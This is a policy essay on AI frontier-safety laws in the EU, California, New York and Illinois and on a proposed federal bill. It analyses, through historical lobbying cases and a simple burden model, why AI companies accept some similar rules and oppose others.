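# What AI Companies' Differing Positions on Similar Rules Reveal About Their Objections

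## The AI rules at issue and four explanations for company opposition

Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union and three American states adopted the first laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All of these laws require developers to plan how to prevent catastrophic harm from their models and to report serious incidents to a government office. Yet some companies have signed or endorsed some of these rules and resisted others, so it is unclear what they objected to.

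On 11 August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to California governor Gavin Newsom while the state was considering new AI safety rules. A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that it would sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) wrote that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California" and asked the state to treat developers that signed it as compliant with its own requirements.

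So OpenAI was ready to accept from the European Union roughly the same rules it did not want California to impose separately. Duplication is the obvious explanation and may be the right one, although a company that already does the work for European regulators should be able to meet a similar Californian duty at little extra cost. Lehane also wanted California to accept a safety agreement with a federal agency in place of compliance, and a voluntary testing agreement is much weaker than a law with published plans and fines. The sentence about similarity does not show whether OpenAI objected to the expense, to regulation by a state, to the rules that might follow, or to the risk of penalties.

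### The laws, the Code and the testing bodies

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It placed duties on developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors, and it required a "kill switch", a means of shutting a model down completely. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report to guide the next attempt. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, lists the kill switch among the bill's most controversial provisions and says that none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes it.

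Wiener's second bill, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law firm O'Melveny, in *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), traces it to the report that Newsom had ordered. It applies to developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and its heavier duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, release a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical incidents. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, puts the maximum fine at $1 million per violation.

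The EU AI Act, enacted in June 2024, is a much broader law, and one part of it governs general-purpose models. Its most demanding duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out steps a developer can take to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign the Code and has to show that it complies in some other way.

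New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The act closely follows California's SB 53 but has a more detailed framework and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, after the state House passed it unanimously. Unlike the other two states' laws, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. By METR's reading, the audit covers whether the company wrote and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). In August 2026, OpenAI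 also asked California for more regulation, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees the same day. The bill would require frameworks, audits and incident reports nationally and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Its preemption clause would displace state laws on the same matter. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets.

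Two government bodies also test models by agreement with the developers. Britain's is the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. The American one, part of NIST in the Commerce Department, became known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release. The White House considered requiring such reviews in 2026, but in June it settled on an order that kept them voluntary.

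CAISI is a small office, and its condition has worsened. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a center that has a new name (CAISSI, the last two letters standing for "Super Intelligence"), has no permanent director, and has published no research since it stopped releasing its reports. Its budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Lehane's proposal would have had the state rely on this office's work instead of its own.

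### Four objections

A **cost objection** is opposition to a rule because complying takes money, staff or time, including when companies have to do nearly the same thing twice. A restaurant owner who has no objection to hygiene rules may still resent filling in one form for the city and a slightly different one for the county.

A **venue objection** is about who makes or enforces a rule, rather than what the rule says. A tenant may accept a landlord's rule about keeping quiet after ten but resent the same rule from the neighbour upstairs. Such an objection can be sincere. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, has a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols, and he opposes broad federal preemption. Yet he told a Washington panel on 1 December that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists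 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

A company raises a **precedent objection** when it opposes a mild rule because accepting it may make stricter or more numerous rules more likely later. Similarly, an employee who is free on Saturday may turn down a shift that day to avoid being asked to work other Saturdays.

A **liability objection** is opposition to being sued or penalised for harm, rather than to the duty to take precautions. A homeowner may clear the snow from the pavement and still oppose an ordinance that lets anyone who slips there sue. The three state laws provide limited grounds for this objection. Crowell & Moring note that, apart from the whistleblower provisions, none of them lets private individuals sue to enforce it. SB 53's fines are for failures such as not publishing a required document, not reporting an incident or not following the company's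 own framework.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same company at once, and Lehane's letter has traces of all four. It mentions duplicated requirements, safety reviews that a state "simply cannot do", the danger of an AI version of California's much-criticised environmental review law, and a liability regime that might drive small developers away.

The word "patchwork", common in this debate, combines several of these explanations. When OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day, it warned in an accompanying post of a patchwork drawn from some 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures. That could mean that many different rules are expensive to follow, that states are the wrong bodies to write them, or that one law will lead to others. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, and SB 53 was still weeks from being signed. As an argument about frontier rules,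 the warning was therefore about laws that might come, so it is closer to an objection about precedent than its language about burden suggests.

### What a lawmaker loses by misreading the objection

A state senator might hear from a company that a bill duplicates the EU Code, take this as an objection to cost, and add a deemed-compliance clause, under which following the Code counts as obeying the state law. If the objection was to cost, the company drops its opposition, and the state gives up little so long as the two sets of duties match. If the objection was to venue, the company keeps asking Congress to displace the state law, and the senator has let officials in Brussels decide much of what that law requires.

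For a company worried about liability, the senator could have kept every duty in the bill but lowered the penalties or limited who may bring a case. An objection about precedent is the hardest for a state to meet, because the company wants assurance about future bills and one legislature cannot bind its successors. Congress can come closer to giving that assurance by barring states from regulating AI.

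Lawmakers can also misread objections in the opposite direction. A lawmaker who treats every complaint about duplicate paperwork as cover for hostility to regulation will refuse an easy fix, such as a common reporting form, that might have won support.

Congress now faces the same problem. A federal floor would displace only weaker state laws, while a ceiling would also displace stricter ones. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said on the panel with Fiefia that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective, and that the question was whether the country had a harmonised national approach. This appears to be an objection about cost, and Schruers stressed the burden of inconsistent rules on smaller businesses. A floor would only partly address that objection, since companies would still have to track every stricter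 state law.

For the frontier laws, however, the current burden of inconsistency looks modest. Crowell & Moring advise clients that the core obligations in California, New York and Illinois are aligned closely enough for a single compliance programme. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the industry's best-known figure, CCIA's estimate that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, covers state AI laws of every sort, and does not measure the burden of inconsistent frontier laws. A member of Congress who treated it as the cost of complying with the three frontier safety laws would greatly overestimate how much a ceiling would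 reduce that burden.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

Three states have frontier safety laws, one in force and two about to be, but there is no federal equivalent. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Since then, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) recounts, the main attempts to override state laws have come from the executive branch: a December 2025 order creating a task force to sue the states, a March 2026 White House legislative framework, and a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July 2026.

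On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text allows that the measures may eventually belong in law.

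Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November's elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and the new members arrive in January. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so the FRONTIER Act will have to be reintroduced, possibly in a different form. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that turns the bill's preemption clause into a floor, a federal minimum that states could exceed. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of her co-author, had described the original as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*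 (Associated Press, 2026) reports no agreement among lawmakers on whether federal rules should preempt state ones at all.

States may well act before Congress. Lau and colleagues count 30 Democratic governors after the election, the party's first majority of governorships since 2011, and six more states where Democrats have taken full control. Republican states may also act. Fiefia withdrew his Utah bill earlier in 2026 but plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

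## What a company's public position can reveal about its preferences

Political scientists faced a similar puzzle long before AI companies existed. Most American employers fought Social Security in the 1930s and Medicare in the 1960s, yet some offered support shortly before each law passed. Even scholars who had access to the letters and testimony disagreed about whether employers had come to want these programmes or had only stopped expecting to defeat them.

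A company's public position on a rule may differ from its genuine preference, which is the rule, or absence of a rule, it would choose if the decision were its own. A strategic position is one it takes in public to influence what passes. For example, a homeowner who wants nothing built next door may speak in favour of a three-storey block at a planning meeting because the developer has applied to build ten storeys. The homeowner does prefer three storeys to ten, but someone reading the minutes would be wrong to conclude that the homeowner likes three-storey blocks.

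### Employers and Social Security

Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, call the difficulty of telling a group's public position from its actual preferences the "problem of preferences". They picture policies along a line, with one group preferring the left end and another the right. If a legislature is choosing between two options near the right end, the group on the left will back whichever is slightly closer to its own end. If that option passes, the group will seem to have won, even though it disliked both options and had already lost the important contest over which options the legislature would consider.

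Their main case is the Social Security Act of 1935, which created federal old-age insurance and led the states to adopt unemployment insurance. Some historians credited business with shaping the act, partly because a few executives had advised the administration on it. One of them, Marion Folsom of Eastman Kodak, estimated that about five per cent of employers favoured anything like the act. In October 1934 Robert Lund, chairman of the National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), spoke privately to a group of prominent employers about the Commerce Department's business advisers. Lund thought almost all of the advisers believed they should oppose unemployment insurance. "Their disposition is to support something which they themselves don't believe in," he said.

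Employers also had reason to play down their opposition to a popular programme. Edwin Witte, the act's chief architect, noticed that business representatives would express vague support for the idea, attack the details, and then ask Congress to delay the bill or split it up.

Support that comes after a law has passed is also hard to interpret. In a 1939 *Fortune* survey, only 17.3 per cent of executives wanted to repeal Social Security, although business had overwhelmingly opposed it four years earlier. Hacker and Pierson suggest that employers may have given up on reversing the law, softened it during implementation, or changed their minds, and that firms the law favoured may have grown while others closed. So a company's support for a law it now follows is weak evidence of why it opposed the bill.

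The same history contains early versions of the objections AI companies raise. Employers backed workmen's compensation, which required them to pay for workplace injuries automatically, largely to escape expensive and unpredictable lawsuits. Many also tolerated mild state laws limiting women's working hours but fought national legislation because they feared it would lead to federal intervention on other social questions.

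A century ago, businesses facing similar state and federal rules preferred state regulation, the reverse of today's preference. Hacker and Pierson argue that business had more power over states than over Washington because a firm can leave a state more easily than a country, and state politicians knew it. So when a company says that a certain level of government is the proper one to regulate it, it may mean that it expects better terms there.

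### What Broockman found in the Medicare archives

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65, became law in July 1965. In *The "Problem of Preferences"* (2012), the political scientist David Broockman used it to examine how a researcher can find out what business groups really wanted. He drew on the files of the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce, recordings of President Johnson's telephone calls, minutes of closed committee sessions, and the papers of two congressmen central to the bill.

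Before November 1964, the business groups opposed Medicare in any form. In a 1960 information kit, NAM made a plain precedent objection, warning members that the plans then before Congress were "an initial step toward a compulsory national health insurance scheme". In January 1964, a Chamber witness, Karl Schlotterbeck, told Congress that the country did not need "social security medicine". That September, NAM was still directing its field staff to get as many businesses as possible to write to Congress against the bill.

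Then the Democrats won a landslide. Later in November NAM told a meeting of corporate leaders that it could depend on only two members of the House Ways and Means Committee, which controlled the bill, to oppose Medicare. It urged members to back an alternative from John Byrnes, the committee's senior Republican, who proposed voluntary insurance with its own financing. In May 1965 Schlotterbeck testified before Congress again. He now agreed that some retired people had trouble paying for hospital care, and he recommended larger cash benefits.

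Support for parts of a proposal can be mistaken for support for having a programme at all. In February 1965 M. E. Feary, who supervised employee benefits at NAM, wrote to Byrnes that five features of his plan could "be strongly supported by industry". Peter Swenson, a leading proponent of the view that business interests drive welfare programmes, read the letter as a sign that those interests had shifted towards Medicare. Broockman points out that the letter compares all five features with the administration's plan, and none with having no programme. NAM's own poll in January 1965 found its members almost unanimously against Medicare in any form.

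Broockman also compared what one politician told different audiences in the same period. Wilbur Mills, the committee's chairman, gave long speeches about pending legislation to Arkansas chambers of commerce and hardly mentioned Medicare, even after it had passed and he could have claimed much of the credit. He told audiences of older people that some version of it was necessary.

Broockman therefore advises tracing stated positions as the strategic setting changes, both over time and between audiences. After the election, a business group that truly wanted Medicare and one that was limiting its losses would both have voiced support for some programme, so only what they said before the election could distinguish them. Broockman repeated the advice in 2019, in *Ascertaining Business's Interests and Political Preferences*, arguing that scholars should study the effect of strategic context like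 that of any other variable, by observing what happens when it changes.

Hacker and Pierson suggested using theory to work out a group's interests in advance. Broockman replies that scholars can rarely settle what is in a company's interest, let alone what the company believes its interest to be. The sociologist Walter Korpi proposed assuming that whoever first puts forward a policy wants it. That rule also fails, because Medicare's opponents designed what became Medicare Part B.

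Part B also shows how a lawmaker can use a position that someone else took for strategic reasons. Byrnes had offered his plan as a substitute and did not expect it to pass. Mills added it to the administration's bill, along with a plan from the American Medical Association, and produced a much larger programme than anyone had proposed. Byrnes had trouble arguing against his own ideas. Mills did not need to know what Byrnes really wanted, because Byrnes had publicly said what he would support.

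A company can also sound more hostile than it is. Broockman gives the example of liberal Democrats who threatened to vote against the Affordable Care Act of 2010 unless it included a public insurance option, although they preferred the act to no reform. A company that would accept a bill has the same reason to withhold support while it can still win amendments.

Medicare was an unusually good case for this method. The economy changed little between 1964 and 1965, so the election stands out as the cause of the shift, and the archives contain private discussions of tactics. Broockman cautions that NAM and the Chamber may not have spoken for every business. Researchers studying AI companies have mostly public documents, and the laws, the models and the politics all changed together between 2024 and 2026. They do have more observations, though, because some states' lobbying records list a company's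 position on each bill.

### Why state rules make companies ask for federal ones

Frontier developers often ask for a federal law, and people tend to take the request as a sign that they accept regulation. It could also be what legal scholars call defensive preemption, in which an industry that expects states to regulate it asks Congress for a uniform law to displace state laws, although it might have preferred no law at all.

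DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, apply the idea to climate change. In the preceding years, Congress had done little while states set renewable energy requirements, capped power plant emissions, regulated vehicle exhausts and began to build regional carbon markets. Because these rules were costly and differed from state to state, industry began to seek federal regulation. Environmental groups were also asking for it, since no group of states could solve the problem alone. DeShazo and Freeman call this convergence the "regulatory sweet spot". They also cite earlier work arguing that the car and soft-coal industries helped to bring about the first significant federal air pollution laws when state laws threatened to become stricter and inconsistent.

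Industry asked for a uniform federal rule that would preempt state rules. It favoured cap-and-trade, under which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits, which would keep costs down. According to DeShazo and Freeman, it also gave companies chances to profit from the design, for example by getting free permits based on past emissions or earning credits for cuts made elsewhere. Companies that asked for a federal law were therefore also asking for a say in how it was written.

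DeShazo and Freeman expected federal climate legislation with cap-and-trade fairly soon, but Congress never passed it. Carmakers did get a national rule. In 2009 the Obama administration announced a single emissions programme that was meant to achieve cuts comparable to California's but gave manufacturers more time, and the companies agreed to drop their lawsuits against California. In HuffPost's *Obama's Roadmap for the Auto Industry* (2009), their trade association welcomed the programme as the end of a "patchwork quilt of conflicting state regulations".

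The national cuts were about as deep as California's, so the depth of the cuts was probably not the main objection. The deal fits several of the remaining explanations equally well. One programme is cheaper to follow than many, which would satisfy a cost objection, and federal control would satisfy a venue objection. A sceptical commentary from the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, also suggests a concern about precedent. It interpreted the California governor's attendance at the announcement as an assurance that the state would not go on to set stricter standards.

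Companies mix these reasons together, as AI companies do when they warn of a patchwork of rules. For example, an industry official told E&E News (2010) that there should be "one uniform congressional policy on greenhouse gases" that was not set state by state and did not overlap with other environmental requirements.

### A simple model

The Medicare and climate cases have the same structure. A company compares a rule with whatever it expects to get otherwise, and its position can change because its expectations do. Let C be the cost of complying with a rule, L the burden of its liability, P the burden of the further rules it may lead to, and V the burden of having this particular body make and enforce it. Let F, the fallback, be the total burden the company expects if the rule fails or if it declines to sign. The company backs the rule when:

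C + L + P + V < F

Suppose, using invented numbers for Medicare, that having no programme would have burdened NAM's members by 0 points, Byrnes's plan by 4 and the administration's plan by 10. If NAM thought before the election that the administration's plan had a 10 per cent chance of passing, its fallback was an expected burden of 1 point, and it should have opposed Byrnes's plan. If the chance rose to 90 per cent afterwards, the fallback became 9 points, and NAM should have backed Byrnes's plan. At both times it would have preferred no programme to Byrnes's plan, and Byrnes's plan to the administration's.

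In a matched pair, a company signs one rule and opposes a similar one. Signing implies that the four burdens of the European rule add up to less than its fallback, and opposing implies the reverse for the state bill. Writing Δ for the state figure minus the European one, the two positions together imply:

ΔC + ΔL + ΔP + ΔV − ΔF > 0

That is one inequality with five unknowns. A close match between the texts helps narrow ΔC but barely narrows the other four.

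The next table shows two invented companies that face the same burdens from a European code but object to a similar state bill for different reasons.

| Invented burden points | European code, both companies | State bill, Company A | State bill, Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost (C) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Liability (L) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Precedent (P) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Venue (V) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 7 |
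| Fallback (F) | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Position | Signs | Opposes | Opposes |

Company A would have to prepare a second set of documents for the state, with different forms and deadlines. Company B can reuse nearly everything it prepared for Europe, but it expects other states to follow with stricter laws. Both oppose the bill, so they look identical from outside. If the state offers deemed compliance and the compliance cost falls to zero, Company A's total drops to 3, below its fallback of 4, and it backs the bill. Company B's total drops only to 6, so it still opposes the bill.

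A third company could bear 8 points in both places and still sign in Europe and oppose the state bill, because its fallback is 9 points in Europe and 4 in the state. This matters a good deal for AI because the EU AI Act binds a developer whether or not it signs the Code, so refusing to sign saves relatively little. When a state bill fails, the company has no state duty unless another bill succeeds. A company could therefore show the same pattern without any special complaint about states, because a state bill can be stopped and the EU law has already passed.

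The model leaves out benefits such as goodwill with regulators or an advantage over smaller rivals, though one could count these as negative burdens. It also assumes that a company opposes only rules that fail the test. A company holding out for amendments may oppose a bill that passes the test, so even the single inequality can't be reliably inferred from its opposition.

### How far one matched pair should move a reader

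A reader can use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each explanation is, given the evidence. The reader starts with a probability for each explanation, multiplies it by how likely that explanation makes the evidence, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. Suppose an undecided reader gives each of the four objections a 25 per cent chance of being the company's main one. The likelihoods below are guesses to illustrate the method.

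| Main objection | Start | Chance of signing there and opposing here | After the matched pair | Chance of still opposing after deemed compliance | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 25% | 0.4 | 20% | 0.1 | 4% |
| Venue | 25% | 0.6 | 30% | 0.5 | 29% |
| Precedent | 25% | 0.5 | 25% | 0.8 | 38% |
| Liability | 25% | 0.5 | 25% | 0.6 | 29% |

The pattern should be least likely if a company objects to cost, because a company that already follows the European rule should find the second one cheaper. It should be most likely if the company objects to venue, because a venue objector would naturally act this way. But the matched pair raises the probability that the objection is about venue only from 25 to 30 per cent, which is hardly enough to change what a legislator should do.

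Readers may choose other likelihoods. Someone who thought a company that mainly objects to venue was three times as likely to show the pattern as a company with any other main objection would put the probability of venue at 50 per cent. That is a real shift, but it leaves an even chance that the main objection is something else. With the figures in the table, it would take five independent matched pairs to bring venue to about 52 per cent. The pairs available for AI companies are not independent, since the same policy staff often write to several states in the same season with the same fallback in mind.

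The deemed-compliance column is more informative. If the company still opposes the rule after the state has removed the duplicate work, the probability that its objection is cost falls from 20 per cent to 4. This is strong evidence because a company that objected to cost would seldom do this, but it does little to distinguish among the other three objections.

### Five tests and what each objection predicts

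The table below lists how a company would be expected to respond in five situations if a single objection drives its position. Companies usually have more than one objection, so their actual responses will often be a mixture of those listed.

| Test | Cost objection | Venue objection | Precedent objection | Liability objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same text in another venue | Opposes there too, unless it already does the work | Accepts it in the venue it prefers | Accepts it where it expects no stricter rules to follow | Opposes there too if the penalties are the same |
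| An offer of deemed compliance | Drops its opposition | May accept, but keeps asking for preemption | Keeps opposing, since other states can still copy the law | Keeps opposing if the penalties remain |
| Floor or ceiling preemption | Prefers a ceiling, but can live with a floor that few states exceed | Insists on a ceiling | Insists on a ceiling | Wants whichever bars state penalties and lawsuits |
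| Removal of liability, with the duties unchanged | Keeps opposing | Keeps opposing | Keeps opposing | Drops its opposition |
| A second similar law, after it complies with the first | Opposes mildly or not at all | Opposes as before | Opposes, or turns to Congress for a ceiling | Opposes, because the law adds another enforcer |

Comparing a company's positions on the same text in two venues does not separate an objection to the venue from an objection to the precedent. A company that distrusts state legislatures and a company that fears fifty successive state laws will both accept from Congress what they refuse from California. Objections to cost and liability also go together, since the work and the penalties are the same whichever legislature passes the law. The test therefore divides the four objections into two pairs, provided that the company's alternatives to accepting the text are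 similar in both venues, which they are not in the European comparison.

A company's request for deemed compliance, which would let it satisfy a state law by meeting another body's standard, doesn't by itself show whether the company objects to the cost of the rules or to the state setting them. If the state grants the request, only a company that objects to the state setting the rules will keep lobbying for federal preemption, so researchers need to examine the company's lobbying in Congress as well as its position on the state bill.

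Calls for a ceiling reveal very little, because every objection in the table is compatible with one. Acceptance of a floor is rarer and is evidence against venue and precedent as a company's real objections, since a floor leaves states free to pass stricter laws. *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change*, a paper from the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that defends state regulation, argues that industry almost always complains of a patchwork when states are stricter than federal law, and infers that the real aim is to weaken regulation. The observation is useful, but it doesn't establish that aim. A national company can usually satisfy a weaker state rule by following the federal one, so only stricter rules add work, and a company sincerely concerned about cost would complain about those too. AI companies will have to take a position on a floor if Representative Trahan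 reintroduces the FRONTIER Act with one.

A state could test whether a company objects to liability or to the cost of compliance by removing only lawsuits over harm and keeping modest fines for failing to publish or report. A company that objects to the cost would still have to do the work, so it would still object. Removing all penalties would be a worse test because the law would be close to voluntary, and the same company could stop opposing it and then do less of the work.

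When a company already complies with one state's law and a second state proposes a similar one, its objections about cost should weaken, while those about venue and liability should persist. The effect on objections about precedent is harder to predict. The company may fight harder because what it feared is happening, or it may decide that the precedent already exists and one more law changes little. OpenAI's endorsement of Illinois's SB 315 after California's SB 53 was in force is the obvious example, though OpenAI's expectations about other laws may also have changed.

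None of the five tests reliably separates objections about venue from objections about precedent, but a sunset clause might. If a state law expired after three years unless the legislature renewed it, a company worried about what the law would lead to should object less, although it could doubt that the legislature would let the law lapse. A company that thinks states should not regulate frontier models should object just as much.

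## How similar the European, federal and state requirements are

A company's positions on two rules are worth comparing only if the rules are alike. If a state bill demanded more than the EU Code of Practice, its strictness alone could explain why a company signed the Code but opposed the bill, without any objection over venue, precedent or liability. Lehane told California that the Code's requirements were similar to those the state was considering. The texts support him on the main duties, since both the Code and SB 53 require a written plan for preventing catastrophes, a report on each new model and notice of serious incidents. They differ on who can read these documents, who tests the models and what happens to a company that doesn't comply.

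The table below compares seven arrangements. It uses SB 1047 as the legislature passed it in August 2024, the RAISE Act as New York amended it in March 2026, and the FRONTIER Act as its sponsors prepared it for introduction in July 2026. The Code has no fines of its own, so its column gives those of the EU AI Act. The last column covers the agreements developers have made with CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain.

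| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required before training | Required; goes to the AI Office | Required | Required, in more detail | Required from 2028 | Required; Commerce sets minimum standards | None |
| Publication | Redacted framework | Summaries, only where necessary | Framework and a report on each model | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | None |
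| Pre-release testing | Required; no release at unreasonable risk | Required, usually with outside evaluators | Company's own tests, with public summaries | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Company's own tests; licensed verifiers review the largest companies | Government tests, if the company agrees |
| Incident-reporting deadline | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours | None |
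| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No compliance audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly | None |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required; Commission can seek a recall | None | None | None | Not required; Commerce can suspend a model | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Company policy and general EU law | Yes | None in the act | Yes | None | None |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general; a new state office for filings | State attorney general; emergency agency for filings | US attorney general, participating state attorneys general, Commerce | Nobody |
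| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per day; $10 million per day for defying a suspension | None |
| Liability for harm | Attorney general could seek damages | Left to other law | Left to other law | Left to other law | Left to other law | Left to other law; verifiers mostly immune | Left to other law |

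### Three similar state laws

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions.

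All three laws require a framework to cover the same ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how it manages risks from using its models internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's client note, calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national standard in practice.

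New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* goes further than California's law in a few ways. A company must describe in detail how it handles each topic. Large developers must also file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the cost of running the law. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports, and it can adopt rules that add reporting and publication requirements. No California agency was given a similar power, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to a few definitions. A company with a precedent objection would have more reason to worry about New York's law, because officials there can add duties without another vote in the legislature.

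The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) combines California's whistleblower rules with New York's deadline and a similar filing requirement, and adds an annual audit. The auditor must employ or hire experts in frontier model safety and may not have a financial interest in the company. The company must let the auditor read unredacted documents, but can require confidentiality and on-site review. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

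### Whether New York requires an audit

Published accounts conflict on whether New York's law also requires an outside audit, partly because the act has had two versions. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the original required large developers to hire a third party each year for an independent compliance audit, and that the amendment dropped the requirement. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, also reports that the final law omits the audit, along with whistleblower protections.

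New York's amended RAISE Act does not require an audit. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, replacing the original article with a new one of ten sections. A company's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and its report on each model must summarise how far outside evaluators took part, but neither provision requires it to hire an auditor. Illinois lists a missing audit among the violations that can lead to a fine, but New York does not. The codified law on the New York State Senate's website has the same ten headings.

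The new office could not easily restore the audit by itself, either, because its rulemaking power mentions additional reporting and publication but not audits.

Because the act changed so much, the date of a company's statement about it matters. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes the bill that went to Hochul in 2025, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they determined would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The final act has no such prohibition. A company that opposed RAISE in the summer of 2025 was opposing a much stricter bill, so comparing its statement with the final text makes the company look more hostile to mild rules than it was.

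Legislators also changed SB 53 before passing it, removing third-party audits that would have begun in 2030 and were still in the bill when Lehane wrote to Newsom.

### The Code and SB 53

According to METR, a company that signs the Code must send its safety framework to the European AI Office, but has to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate a systemic risk. The same condition applies to the report on each model, which the company must submit before putting the model on the EU market. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework on its website without any such condition. The developer may redact only what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must explain the redactions and keep the original text for five years.

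Publishing the documents adds little work, because a company has to write them in either case, but it does add exposure. Journalists, rivals and lawyers for injured people can compare a public framework with what the company did, and in California any departure from the framework is a violation. A company might accept the Code and resist SB 53 for that reason, and its objection would then be more about liability than cost. The added exposure was smaller for the major developers, which, according to SB 53's findings, had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily. For them, the main change was that the state could now fine them for not following their frameworks.

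The Code demands more than SB 53 in most other respects. A signatory should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similarly safe to an existing one, and at least every six months afterwards for its most capable models. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release and, where appropriate, access to its internal workings and to a version with few safeguards. The company must also justify to the AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable. Under SB 53, a company publishes summaries of the assessments its own framework calls for, and it decides in that framework how much to use outside evaluators, if at all.

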